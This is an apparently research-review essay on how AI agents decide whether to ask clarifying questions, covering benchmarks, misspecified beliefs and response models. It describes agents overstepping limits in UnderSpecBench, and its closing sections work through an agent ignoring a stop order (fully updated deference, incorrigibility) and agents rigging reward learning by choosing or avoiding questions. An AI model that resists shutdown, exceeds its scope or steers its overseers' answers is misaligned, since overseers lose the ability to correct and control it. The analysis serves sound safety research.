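In 20 Questions, every fact that narrows the list helps the player, because the only decision is which object to name. In most practical work, though, an agent can learn something about the overseer's situation that doesn't change what it would do. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduces Ask2Decide, a benchmark that tests whether agents ask about the facts that affect their decisions.

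### Facts that change the plan

Each of the 43 tasks calls for a plan, such as a set of delivery routes or a staff schedule. The agent receives a short request and incomplete or outdated records. An operator, who plays the overseer, knows a few facts about the day that the records lack. The agent can question the operator and run an optimisation solver before submitting a plan. If the operator rejects the plan, the agent may revise it up to twice, but the main score depends on the first plan.

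A solver can work out how much each hidden fact matters. The loss ℓ of a plan is 1 if nobody could carry it out, and otherwise the fraction by which it falls short of the best plan, capped at 1. The regret of not knowing a fact h is

Δ(h) = minₓ max { ℓ(x) if h is false, ℓ(x) if h is true }.

The solver finds the plan with the smallest worst-case loss across the two cases. If one plan is best in both cases, the regret is zero.

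In one task, an agent plans rides for two vehicles. Vehicle 1 has to be back by 10:00, although the records say 11:40, and this fact has a regret of 0.353 for an agent that knows only the records. Vehicle 2 has to be back by 10:40, but the best plan is the same with or without that deadline, so this fact has a regret of zero. Tang and colleagues call the second fact a twin: it has the same form as a fact that matters but concerns another object and leaves the best plan unchanged. An agent that chose questions only to learn more about the day would have no reason to ask about one vehicle before the other.

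A fact can also affect the outcome without affecting the decision. In a candy-blending task, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best blend stays the same. The regret is zero because no plan could have avoided the loss.

Regret depends on what else the agent knows. The deadline for vehicle 1 has far lower regret (0.007) when the agent knows all the other facts. A 25-minute limit on rides has zero regret by itself but 0.141 once the agent knows the rest. The question to one of two colleagues about the shared drafts behaves similarly. Twins have zero regret whether the agent knows only the records or everything else.

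Unlike VoI, regret doesn't depend on probabilities. A fact with high regret may have little VoI if the agent has good reason to think it false. But a fact with zero regret has zero VoI at any probability, so questions about twins are a fair measure of wasted effort.

| Model | Questions per task | Relevant facts learned | Twins learned | First plan impossible to carry out | Loss of first plan | Loss when given all facts |
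|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 52% | 41% | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 39% | 32% | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 43% | 38% | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 3% | 0% | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 |

The models could plan well when they had the facts, but their questions barely favoured relevant facts over the irrelevant twins. For each of the three models that asked regularly, the confidence intervals for relevant facts and twins overlap. On 17 larger tasks, the preference disappeared. In those tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task and learned 37% of the relevant facts and 39% of the twins.

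One rule of the benchmark makes the agents look worse than they might in practice. The operator answers only questions about specific objects, so asking "Any other constraints?" yields no information. Many people would answer that easy question, and a real dispatcher might mention the early return. The rule is necessary to measure how agents choose among specific questions. Tang and colleagues suggest using the solver to rank an agent's questions by regret, but nobody has yet tested this on these tasks.

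### What people leave out

Before the main test, Tang and colleagues asked 19 people to play the operator in 79 sessions covering 22 of the tasks. They weren't experts, so they received notes with the hidden facts and could see whether each plan would work. Their replies were short, averaging 24 characters excluding spaces and punctuation, and they disclosed about 1.4 facts at a time. After a wrong plan, 43% of their replies rejected the plan or gave a hint without stating the fact that would correct it. A language model given simple instructions to play the operator left out the fact only 7% of the time.

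Tang and colleagues used these sessions to build a second simulated operator, which omits the correcting fact 48% of the time, and used it for the results in the table above. Its replies are closer to the human ones on average, but they calibrated it on a small group of people who had the answers in front of them and no stake in the plan.

Omissions make it less attractive to act first and wait for a correction. In the earlier example with four naming styles and a penalty of 0.3 for a question or a correction, picking a style and waiting was better than asking, but every correction named the right style. Suppose instead that some corrections say only "not that one", after which the agent picks again from the remaining styles:

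| Corrections that omit the right style | Expected penalty of picking and waiting | Penalty of asking first |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.225 | 0.300 |
| 7% | 0.236 | 0.300 |
| 43% | 0.303 | 0.300 |

At the simple simulated operator's rate, the agent should still pick a style and wait, but at the human rate, asking is slightly better. An agent trained or tuned with overly helpful simulated users could therefore learn to guess too often.

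People may also fail to answer a direct question. If this happens with probability q, regardless of what the overseer wants, the question's value is multiplied by 1 − q. The study didn't measure q for direct questions, but if it were 43%, the value of asking about the drafts would fall from 1.8 to 1.03. With a question cost of 1, the question would be barely worth asking.

### Acting on the wrong target

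In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied tasks where a wrong guess can delete data or disrupt a service, whereas a poor delivery plan in Ask2Decide does no damage. Their benchmark, UnderSpecBench, has 69 kinds of operations task, such as deleting stale code branches or rolling back a release. Each is based on a documented incident, vulnerability or tool behaviour.

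The researchers wrote 32 versions of each instruction, 2,208 in total. The versions varied in how clearly they stated the intended action (four levels), how precisely they identified the target (four levels), and whether the action took place on a contained system or a shared one where a mistake would spread (two levels). The agents worked in isolated test environments and didn't need permission for individual actions. A program then checked whether they had changed the wrong object or done more than the task required.

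| Agent software and model | Asked a question | Acted safely | Crossed a boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44.5% | 21.4% | 27.0% |
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.3% | 19.8% | 27.9% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 31.8% | 15.5% | 32.6% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 10.5% | 25.3% | 32.2% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 1.7% | 36.8% | 46.3% |

In most of the remaining runs, the agent stopped after an analysis or a plan. Of the runs in which the agent acted, 55.8% to 67.8% crossed a boundary, depending on the configuration. When the instruction named a unique target, 67.9% of actions were safe, compared with 8.6% for the vaguest targets, such as "the old one".

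Agents asked more often as the target became vaguer, which is consistent with all of the criteria. But unlike a VoI agent, they hardly responded to the stakes, acting in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% on shared ones. This test is imperfect because the researchers changed only the wording of the instruction, so an agent that inspected the environment would have found the same system either way. The models are also small or old by late 2026 standards.

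How often a model asked questions also depended on the software around it. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode, where it tended to stop with a dry run instead. Ji and colleagues suspect that asking is easier in Codex because Codex provides an explicit tool for it.

OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, gives an example similar to the folder one, in which a user asks the assistant to clean up a desktop and it deletes all the files. To prevent this, the assistant should consider which actions are sensitive to its assumptions about the user's intent and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". This is an informal version of VoI that leaves the model to judge the threshold for asking.

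The Model Spec's general rule about stating assumptions and asking questions has little formal weight. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, lists it as a guideline, the lowest level of authority in the spec. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe two stronger-sounding principles, added in September 2025, under which agents should act only within an agreed scope and prefer reversible approaches. OpenAI's summary of the most recent update, on August 18, 2026, mentions no change to the rule on questions. OpenAI also describes the Model Spec as partly a target for future behaviour, so it isn't evidence of what the models do now.

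### Missing goals and missing rules

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared different kinds of missing information. It took 48 computer tasks, such as setting folder permissions or transcribing audio, and made the goal, context or constraints either ambiguous or absent. It tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in each of four harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work). Three attempts at every combination made 20,160 runs.

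Nobody answered the agents' questions. Instead, Huang and colleagues estimated what answers would have achieved. Whenever an agent asked something, they replaced the result with the average result of the same model and harness on the fully specified task. The table shows the versions with information removed:

| Missing information | Task completed | Constraints respected | Both | Both, with estimated answers |
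|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | not applicable |
| Goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0% | 3.2% |

An agent without a goal gets stuck and has a reason to ask, but one that hasn't been told about a prohibition can finish the task without noticing that anything is missing. The scoring partly explains the zero in the last row, because it held agents to rules that the instructions no longer stated. Still, a missing prohibition is the more dangerous gap for an overseer who forgets to say that the drafts are off limits.

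The estimates assume that one question gets all the missing information, which is optimistic given how people replied in Ask2Decide. They also depend on how often agents ask. With the NullClaw harness, agents asked questions in 26.6% of runs with unclear instructions, while the averages for the other three harnesses ranged from 8.5% to 10.7%. The rate depended more on the harness than on the model.

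### When an answer still helps

An answer loses value as the agent does work that depends on it. Once it has deleted the drafts, asking whether to keep them is useless, but an answer about naming styles is still useful after the agent has renamed half the files. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) bound an answer's value at a given moment by its value at the start multiplied by the share of the work so far that doesn't depend on the missing information.

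Researchers tested the effect of timing on 84 tasks with missing information, using four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agents couldn't ask questions. Instead, the researchers supplied the missing information once the agent had taken 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions the same model needed with full instructions. The scores below show how often at least one of three attempts succeeded. MCP-Atlas has short tasks with online tools, and SWE-Bench Pro has code repairs that can take more than 100 actions. "Input" means information about which data to use.

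| Information arrives | MCP-Atlas, goal | MCP-Atlas, input | SWE-Bench Pro, goal | SWE-Bench Pro, input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| After 10% | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| After 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| After 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| After 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| After 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.63 |

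On MCP-Atlas, an answer about the goal lost most of its value between 10% and 30% of the way through the task. On SWE-Bench Pro, even answers at 90% were better than none for goals, inputs and constraints, which contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that any answer after the midpoint is worse than none. Each cell covers only 18 to 28 combinations of model and task, so small differences mean little.

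In a separate study, Gulati and colleagues let three models ask a simulated user questions in 100 sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, with its first question halfway through on average, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. They conclude that no model asks at the best time. But these sessions came from a third benchmark, TheAgentCompany, whose tasks were so hard that the timing of the answer made little measurable difference, so it isn't clear that earlier questions would have helped.

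A disadvantage of asking early is that the agent may not yet have looked for the answer itself. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) examined 100 real sessions between people and coding agents. In 56% of them, the first instruction left out requirements that later proved necessary. But 52% of the useful requirements that people added later could have come from the project.

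Sometimes the user doesn't know the answer to an agent's question. In one example, a user asks for a module that retries failed payments. The logs show that payments that time out have usually gone through, so a simple retry would charge customers twice. The user hasn't seen this, so asking them wouldn't help. On a benchmark of such tasks, the success rates of eight recent models fell by 53 to 67 percentage points when they received only the user's partial instruction. Telling the models to treat the instruction as evidence and investigate the project improved their scores by 16 to 34 points compared with telling them to follow it literally.

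### Questions in daily use

Benchmarks don't show how often agents ask for clarification during ordinary work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined a sample of 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and found that it asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it also asked more than twice as often as people interrupted it, according to a summary posted by CFA UK, an association of investment professionals.

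Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for stops and interruptions into groups. These were the most common:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
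| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

These figures don't show whether Claude Code asked the right questions. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessarily, and that product features such as a planning mode may affect the rate. When users interrupted to supply missing context, the agent perhaps should have asked for it earlier, but some of that context may have involved facts it had no reason to suspect.

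Experienced users rely more on correction. New users let Claude Code run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users who have completed 750 sessions. Interruptions also rise with experience, from 5% of turns to about 9%. Correcting the agent instead of approving each action is often reasonable, because most mistakes in code are easy to undo. In a separate sample of almost a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, Claude classified only 0.8% as irreversible.

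### What questions cost people

Most methods penalize each question by an amount the researchers chose, and the available measurements of the real burden on users are indirect. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) counts how many turns a coding agent needs to recover missing requirements. Among eleven agents, the average ranged from 1.49 turns for GPT5-Coder to 2.40 for Qwen2.5-Coder. The simulated users followed scripts, so the measure doesn't include the time a person spends reading a question, thinking about it and returning to other work.

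Repeated requests can also make the answers less reliable. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts, which Anthropic connects to approval fatigue. The figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the actions may be fine. But a little carelessness can make permission worthless, as with the hurried overseer.

Suppose every overseer who wants the drafts deleted says "yes", and a share f of those who want to keep them also says "yes" without reading the question. An agent that deletes the drafts after a "yes" then has an expected loss of 0.1 × f × 100 = 10f, so the question is worth 1.8 − 10f. If f is above 18%, the agent does better by always keeping the drafts. In this example, an approval rate of 93% would mean that f is 30%, because 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.93. The agent would then lose 3 on average by trusting the answer, compared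 with 1.8 if it never asked.

A trivial question can therefore reduce the value of an important one that follows. The question about naming styles is worth 0.75 and the penalty for asking is 0.6, so it seems worth asking, for a net gain of 0.15. But if the extra prompt raises f from 5% to 7%, the later question about the drafts loses 0.2 in value, which is more than the agent gained.

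## When the true goal is not among the hypotheses

An overseer who approves a prompt without reading it breaks an assumption behind every criterion so far. D-optimality, EIG and VoI all presuppose that one of the agent's hypotheses, combined with its response model, describes how the overseer really answers. If none does, the model is misspecified. This can happen in three ways:

| What is wrong | Example |
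|---|---|
| The goal is missing | The overseer wants the folder compressed and sent to a colleague, and no hypothesis includes that |
| The response model is wrong | The true goal is on the list, but the overseer answers more carelessly than the agent assumes |
| The choice set is wrong | The agent offers four layouts, only two fit on the overseer's screen, and the agent treats the other two as rejected |

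Even when the true goal is among the hypotheses, an agent can become more confident in a wrong one if it underestimates how often the overseer answers incorrectly. Suppose the agent starts out 90% sure that it may delete the drafts and assumes that one answer in ten is wrong. The overseer wants to keep the drafts but is in a hurry and gives the wrong answer six times out of ten. After six wrong answers and four correct ones, the agent's odds that it may delete the drafts have risen from 9:1 to 729:1.

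### The least wrong hypothesis

If the agent's hypotheses leave out the true goal, it can be misled even when every answer is truthful. Suppose the agent asks whether to keep or delete individual drafts, and considers two kinds of overseer. The real overseer keeps drafts made for one particular client, a rule that neither hypothesis includes. Those drafts make up half of the recent ones and half of the old ones.

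| | Recent drafts to keep | Old drafts to keep |
|---|---|---|
| H1: keeps most things | 80% | 60% |
| H2: keeps little | 30% | 5% |
| The real overseer | 50% | 50% |

At even odds between H1 and H2, a question about an old draft has an EIG of 0.28 bits, and a question about a recent one has 0.19. Questions about old drafts also have the higher EIG at all other odds, so an agent that maximises EIG asks only about old drafts. Each "keep" answer multiplies the odds on H1 by 0.6/0.05 = 12, and each "delete" multiplies them by 0.4/0.95 = 0.42. After five of each, the odds are about 3,300 to 1 for H1.

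If the agent had asked about recent drafts instead, the same even split of answers would have favoured H2 by 3.9 to 1 after ten questions and by about 3,500 to 1 after sixty.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence explains why. If p*(y | x) is the real probability of answer y to question x, the divergence of a hypothesis θ is

D(θ, x) = Σ p*(y | x) log₂ [ p*(y | x) / p(y | θ, x) ].

It measures how many bits per answer the hypothesis loses, on average, compared with a perfect prediction. Here are the values for the example:

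| | Recent drafts | Old drafts |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| H2 | 0.13 | 1.20 |

If the agent asks question x a share π(x) of the time, its belief settles on the hypothesis θ with the smallest Σ π(x) D(θ, x). The general result goes back to a 1966 paper by R. H. Berk. When the true goal is on the list and the response model is right, the true goal's divergence is zero for every question, so the choice of questions affects only how fast the agent learns. Otherwise, the choice can also determine which hypothesis the agent settles on. In the example, the agent settles on H2 only if more than 86% of its questions are about recent drafts.

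### Certain, wrong and finished

After asking ten questions about old drafts, the agent expects another one to yield only 0.0003 bits. No single answer could change its decision, so the VoI is zero and it stops asking. The answers don't look unusual under H1 either, since H1 predicted six "keeps" in ten and the agent heard five.

The damage depends on which wrong hypothesis the agent settles on. Suppose the loss is 10 for deleting a wanted draft and 1 for keeping an unwanted one. An agent that is sure of H1 keeps everything, which leaves some clutter. An agent that has asked only about recent drafts and is sure of H2 deletes the old ones, because it expects a loss per draft of 0.5 from deleting them and 0.95 from keeping them. The real losses per draft are 5 from deleting and 0.5 from keeping.

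Roughly ten questions about old drafts would bring this second agent back to even odds, but it doesn't ask them because it thinks the answers would almost certainly confirm what it already believes. EIG and VoI fall when the agent expects to learn little more, whether or not it has found the right answer.

### When random questions do better

The same problem affects estimates of continuous quantities. Suppose an overseer's rating of a layout is x², where x is a feature between 0 and 1, but the agent fits a straight line. The D-optimal design for a line puts half the questions at each end of the range, so the agent learns the line y = x, which has a mean squared error of 1/30 over the range. Random questions would lead it towards the best possible line, y = x − 1/6, which has an error of 1/180. The D-optimal agent's error is six times as large, and asking more questions at the two ends won't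 reduce it.

Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, compared questions chosen by expected information gain (EIG) with random ones in 1,000 simulated experiments of 100 questions each. The true curve was quadratic. When the learner fitted a quadratic or a cubic, the EIG questions reduced prediction error faster, but both methods reached the same final error. When the learner fitted a line, the EIG questions led to worse predictions than random ones. This disadvantage grew as the best available model diverged further from the truth.

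They found the same pattern in a simulation of preference learning. The learner chose from 200 gambles, each with one possible gain and one possible loss, and asked simulated people whether they would accept. It assumed that people follow expected utility theory, the classical model of rational choice. EIG worked well when the simulated people did follow it, but did systematically worse than random selection when they followed cumulative prospect theory, which describes real choices better.

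The learner did better in both settings when it assumed more noise. In the regression experiments, raising the assumed standard deviation tenfold removed nearly all of the disadvantage. The benefit remained when Sloman and colleagues kept the original questions, so most of it came from the wider spread of the learner's predictions. However, a learner that assumes more noise learns less from each answer.

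Some modelling errors are less harmful than this. BED-LLM kept its advantage in 20 Questions when a different language model gave the answers, although the true target in that test was something the agent could list.

### Expected and actual information

EIG uses the agent's own model to predict the answers, so a wrong model also gives a wrong value for the question. Catanach and Das (2023), in *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification*, separate the two. Their expected generalized information gain is

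EGIG(x) = Σ p*(θ, y | x) log₂ [ p(θ | y, x) / p(θ) ].

The real process p* generates the answers, while the agent updates with its own model p. Unlike EIG, the result can be negative.

If the agent's response model is right, it gains 0.21 bits from asking the hurried overseer in the first worked example. If it instead assumes that only one answer in a thousand is wrong, it expects to gain 0.46 bits but loses 0.10 on average. Most answers still improve its belief slightly, but the wrong ones leave it almost certain of something false.

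Computing EGIG exactly requires knowing the real process. Catanach and Das suggest averaging it over a set of plausible alternatives, or measuring how sensitive it is to small changes in the model. When they chose an additional sensor for a simplified model of an F-16 aircraft, this sensitivity varied about fourfold between designs, while EIG varied much less. A designer could therefore get a much more robust design by accepting slightly less expected information. They also propose a measure of how well an experiment would expose a wrong model.

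### R-IDeA and its three terms

Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, try to build robustness into the choice of question itself. They start by splitting the prediction error. Let f* be the true function, f̄ the best approximation among the available models, and f̂ the model learned from the answers. If E averages over the inputs the model will meet in use, then

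E[(f̂ − f*)²] = E[(f̄ − f*)²] + E[(f̂ − f̄)²] + 2E[(f̄ − f*)(f̂ − f̄)].

The first term is the misspecification bias, which no choice of questions can change. The second is the estimation bias, the gap between the learned model and the best available one. The third, called error amplification or de-amplification, is positive if the two biases tend to be in the same direction and negative if they tend to cancel.

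In the straight-line example, the total of 1/30 splits into 1/180 of misspecification bias and 5/180 of estimation bias. The third term is zero because the errors of the best line are uncorrelated with every other line. That term can matter for nonlinear models, where the errors of the best fit aren't generally uncorrelated with the other candidates.

The paper then bounds the error. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is no more than

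C∞ · (B∞² + 128 y∞² log(|F|/δ) / (3n) − √3 Â) if Â ≥ 0, and

C∞ · (B∞² + 224 y∞² log(|F|/δ) / (3n) − 2Â) if Â < 0.

- C∞ is the largest ratio between how common an input is in use and how common it is among the questions.
- B∞ is the largest gap between f̄ and f*.
- y∞ limits the size of the outcomes, |F| is the number of functions the learner considers, and n is the number of answers.
- Â is the average of (f̂ − f̄)(f̄ − f*) over the questions.

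The most useful part is the product of C∞ and B∞², which means that neglecting a common kind of input multiplies the damage from a wrong model. C∞ is infinite for the D-optimal design for a line, which includes no questions about the middle of the range. An agent avoids this if it asks about old and recent drafts in proportion to how often they occur, and its belief then settles on the hypothesis that best predicts the folder as a whole.

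The role of Â is harder to justify. A positive product raises the error in the decomposition but lowers it in the bound. Tang and colleagues explain that when a question is asked where the two gaps agree, the answer can correct the model there. This is a reasonable way to choose the next question, but the bound describes a model that has already learned from the answers. The proof also shows that the learned model's error on the questions exceeds the best model's by at least 2Â. A larger Â therefore lowers the upper limit on the error while raising the lower limit.

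The bound is also loose. If outcomes lie between −1 and 1, the squared error can be at most 4. With a thousand candidate functions, δ = 0.05 and Â = 0, the bound stays above 4 until the learner has about 106 answers, whereas the experiments used 10 to 30.

The resulting criterion, R-IDeA, multiplies three factors:

EIG(x) · (1 − λ · MMD after x / MMD before x) · sigmoid((|f̂(x) − g(x)| − τ) / κ).

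MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures how much the questions so far differ from the inputs the model will receive in use, so the second factor favours representative questions. The third factor is a proxy for de-amplification. Since f̄ is unknown, the method trains a substitute g to fit the same answers while staying at least τ away from f̂, and it favours inputs where g and f̂ differ. The sigmoid is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, λ weights representativeness, and κ controls how smooth the cut-off is.

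The paper's proof that a large enough gap between f̂ and f̄ guarantees a positive product fails, because the size of the gap doesn't determine its direction. For example, the learned line x + 1/6 is 1/3 above the best line everywhere, which just meets the paper's threshold, but the product is negative at x = 0 because the best line is below the true curve there. In practice, the third factor leads the learner to choose inputs where two models fitted to the same answers disagree, which may be useful for other reasons.

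The researchers tested the criterion on three tasks: fitting a line to a quadratic curve, locating two sound sources from their combined signal, and choosing when to take blood samples to track a drug. In the main comparison for each task, R-IDeA had a lower error than random questions, EIG alone, and EIG with only the representativeness factor. Its questions on the sound and drug tasks were the least representative of any method compared, so representativeness can't explain its advantage there. In the line-fitting task, the third term of the error is zero for any line, so the improvement must come from a smaller estimation bias.

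R-IDeA's success depends on its settings. With a low weight on representativeness, it did worse than random questions on the drug task and on a more strongly misspecified version of the curve. With a high weight, it did worse than random questions on the sound task. Tang and colleagues leave the choice of settings to future work. This is a serious gap because an agent that doesn't know how its model is wrong can't tune the settings by comparing its predictions with the truth.

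### Which response models tolerate mistakes

Research on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from someone's behaviour, asks which errors would still let a learner find the right goal. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume unlimited data and require the learned reward to have exactly the same best policies as the true one. They compare three response models:

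| Assumed behaviour | Errors that still leave the best policies unchanged |
|---|---|
| Always optimal | None |
| Boltzmann: better actions are exponentially more likely | Any behaviour in which every action is possible and the best ones are the most likely |
| Maximum causal entropy: high reward combined with varied behaviour | A wrong weight on variety, and other errors that are hard to describe simply |

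With two options, the Boltzmann model is the Bradley-Terry model, so this result also applies to comparisons. The overseer's mistakes need not follow the assumed curve, as long as the better option remains the more likely choice. But a learner that needs the full ranking of policies can tolerate an error only in the temperature, the parameter for how consistently people choose the better option.

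None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount rate (how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one) or to wrong assumptions about what actions lead to. Suppose an overseer prefers a result worth 1 today to a result worth 1.5 tomorrow, because a day's delay reduces a reward's value to 60%. An agent that assumes the delay reduces it only to 95% concludes that tomorrow's result is worth at most 1.05. It would then choose a result worth 1.2 over that one, even if both were available immediately. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends these negative results to a wide class of response models.

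The positive result requires that some reward function in the model reproduce the observed behaviour exactly. That is plausible if the agent considers every possible reward function, but not if it considers only two kinds of overseer or weighted sums of a few features. The theorem therefore covers cases where the response model is wrong, but it gives no guarantee when the true goal is missing from the hypotheses.

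*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) found that very mild misspecification of the model can cause very large errors in the reward. The paper used a measure of distance instead of the yes-or-no test of whether the best policies are exactly the same, which may be too strict when the error in the reward is small.

### Options the overseer never had

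What a choice shows about a person's goal depends on the options they were offered. Suppose a program shows the overseer two plans, "delete all the drafts" and "delete half of them". The overseer wants to keep as many drafts as possible and picks the second. The agent mistakenly interprets the choice as if the options had been to delete half, archive everything or leave everything alone.

Suppose the agent considers two possible overseers, one who loses 4 units of utility if all the drafts are deleted and one who gains 4, with the loss or gain proportional to the share deleted. Under the Boltzmann model, this choice is 7.4 to 1 evidence for the overseer who wants to keep drafts if the agent uses the real options, but 12 to 1 evidence for the one who wants them deleted if it uses the options it assumes.

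Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, tested such errors in small simulated worlds where a robot learned from a demonstration how much a person wanted to avoid lava. They measured regret against a robot that knew which demonstrations the person could have given:

| Could the person give the best demonstration? | The robot's assumed options | Average regret |
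|---|---|---|
| yes | too few | 0.04 |
| yes | too many | −0.04 |
| yes | some missing, some wrongly added | −0.001 |
| no | too many | 0.23 |
| no | some missing, some wrongly added | 2.06 |

The last row includes the drafts example, in which the person picks the lesser evil and the robot infers that they picked the worst option. Regret in that row reached 24.7 in one run, although the median was zero in every row. The first two rows mirror each other because swapping the real and assumed options turns one error into the other. Freedman and colleagues proved that the average regret is zero if both sets are drawn symmetrically and the person would make the same choice from either.

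They suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, because this makes the case in the last row less likely. An explicit question helps more directly if the overseer saw all the options, because the agent knows which ones it offered. The risk is greater with corrections, demonstrations and silence, where the agent has to guess what else the overseer could have done.

### An order to stop

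A wrong model becomes more serious if the agent also treats the overseer's orders as evidence of what the overseer wants. An agent unsure of this has a reason to obey an order to stop, because the order suggests its plan is harmful. In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that such an agent can have an incentive to accept being switched off, even if nobody programmed it to.

But the incentive lasts only while the order could change the agent's decision. Suppose the agent is 3,500 to 1 sure that the overseer wants the drafts deleted and assumes that one order in ten is a mistake. An order to stop lowers those odds only to about 390 to 1. With the original losses of 100 for deleting wanted drafts and 2 for keeping unwanted ones, the agent expects a loss of 0.26 from going ahead and 1.99 from obeying, so it deletes the drafts. Once the agent has learned what it expects to learn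 from the overseer, it has no reason to defer. AI safety researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference.

One reply is that this is how a good assistant should behave. If its beliefs are right, the order probably was a mistake, and ignoring it serves the overseer better on average. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that the theorems behind this reply assume a correct belief, while people need an off switch most when the system's beliefs are wrong. (CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, an earlier name for the assistance game.)

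Carey's example has a single sign error. A system can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the person knows which. With probability 0.1, a programmer has accidentally given the system the formula 2 + 52θ instead. The faulty system then prefers the risky action whatever θ is, so information from the person about θ has no value to it. In the 5% of cases where the system is faulty and θ is 1, the result is −50, which contributes −2.5 to the average. Even the best possible outcomes in the other 95% of cases can't make up for this loss.

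Adding an off switch doesn't help if the system decides whether to obey it, because continuing also scores higher than stopping under the faulty formula. If the programmers hard-code obedience, the person can order the safe action and then a shutdown, for an average reward of 0.9. However, a faulty system may avoid the situation in which the switch works if it can. Rewarding the system for shutting down can make a working system shut down as well, and replacing exactly the reward it would lose doesn't keep it from avoiding the switch if doing so brings even a trivial benefit.

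Another reply is to give the agent enough uncertainty that it never becomes sure of something false. Carey objects that the agent would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, which is computationally intractable. He prefers a small, verified shutdown module that works even if the rest of the system contains errors, although the agent must also have no incentive to disable it. In the folder example, an order to stop should halt the deletion whatever the agent believes about the drafts.

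### Steering the answer

An agent that chooses its own questions might choose ones that lead it to infer a convenient goal. Bayes' rule seems to prevent this, because the posteriors average to the prior, so the agent cannot expect any question to shift its belief in a particular direction.

But that average uses the agent's own predictions. If H1 and H2 start at even odds, a "keep" about an old draft raises the probability of H1 to 0.92, and a "delete" lowers it to 0.30. The agent expects a "keep" 32.5% of the time, but the real overseer says it half the time, so asking about an old draft raises the probability of H1 to 0.61 on average. Asking about a recent draft lowers it to 0.47. Anyone who knows how the overseer really answers can therefore steer the agent's belief by choosing the question, and so could another part of the same system. If developers train the part that picks questions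 by trial and error, and reward it for high scores under the learned goal, it may learn to favour questions that lead to a goal that is easy to score well on.

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study agents that learn a reward function while maximising it in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. In their example, a child decides between becoming a banker, which brings a reward of 10, and a doctor, which brings 1. The child adopts the career recommended by the first parent it asks. If the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", it can choose its goal by choosing which parent to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable.

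They turned this into a small grid world where each step reduces the reward by 0.1, and trained an agent for each case. For the comparison agent, the correct career is always the one the mother would recommend, whether or not the agent asks her.

| What the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Reward it expects | Reward by the mother's answer | Comparison agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
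| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | asks the mother, although it knows the answer | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | asks nobody and takes the banker's money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each says either, independently | asks the father, who is closer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the second row, the agent avoids asking because it knows the answer would commit it to the less rewarding career. An agent rewarded for finishing a clean-up could have the same reason not to ask whether it may delete the drafts.

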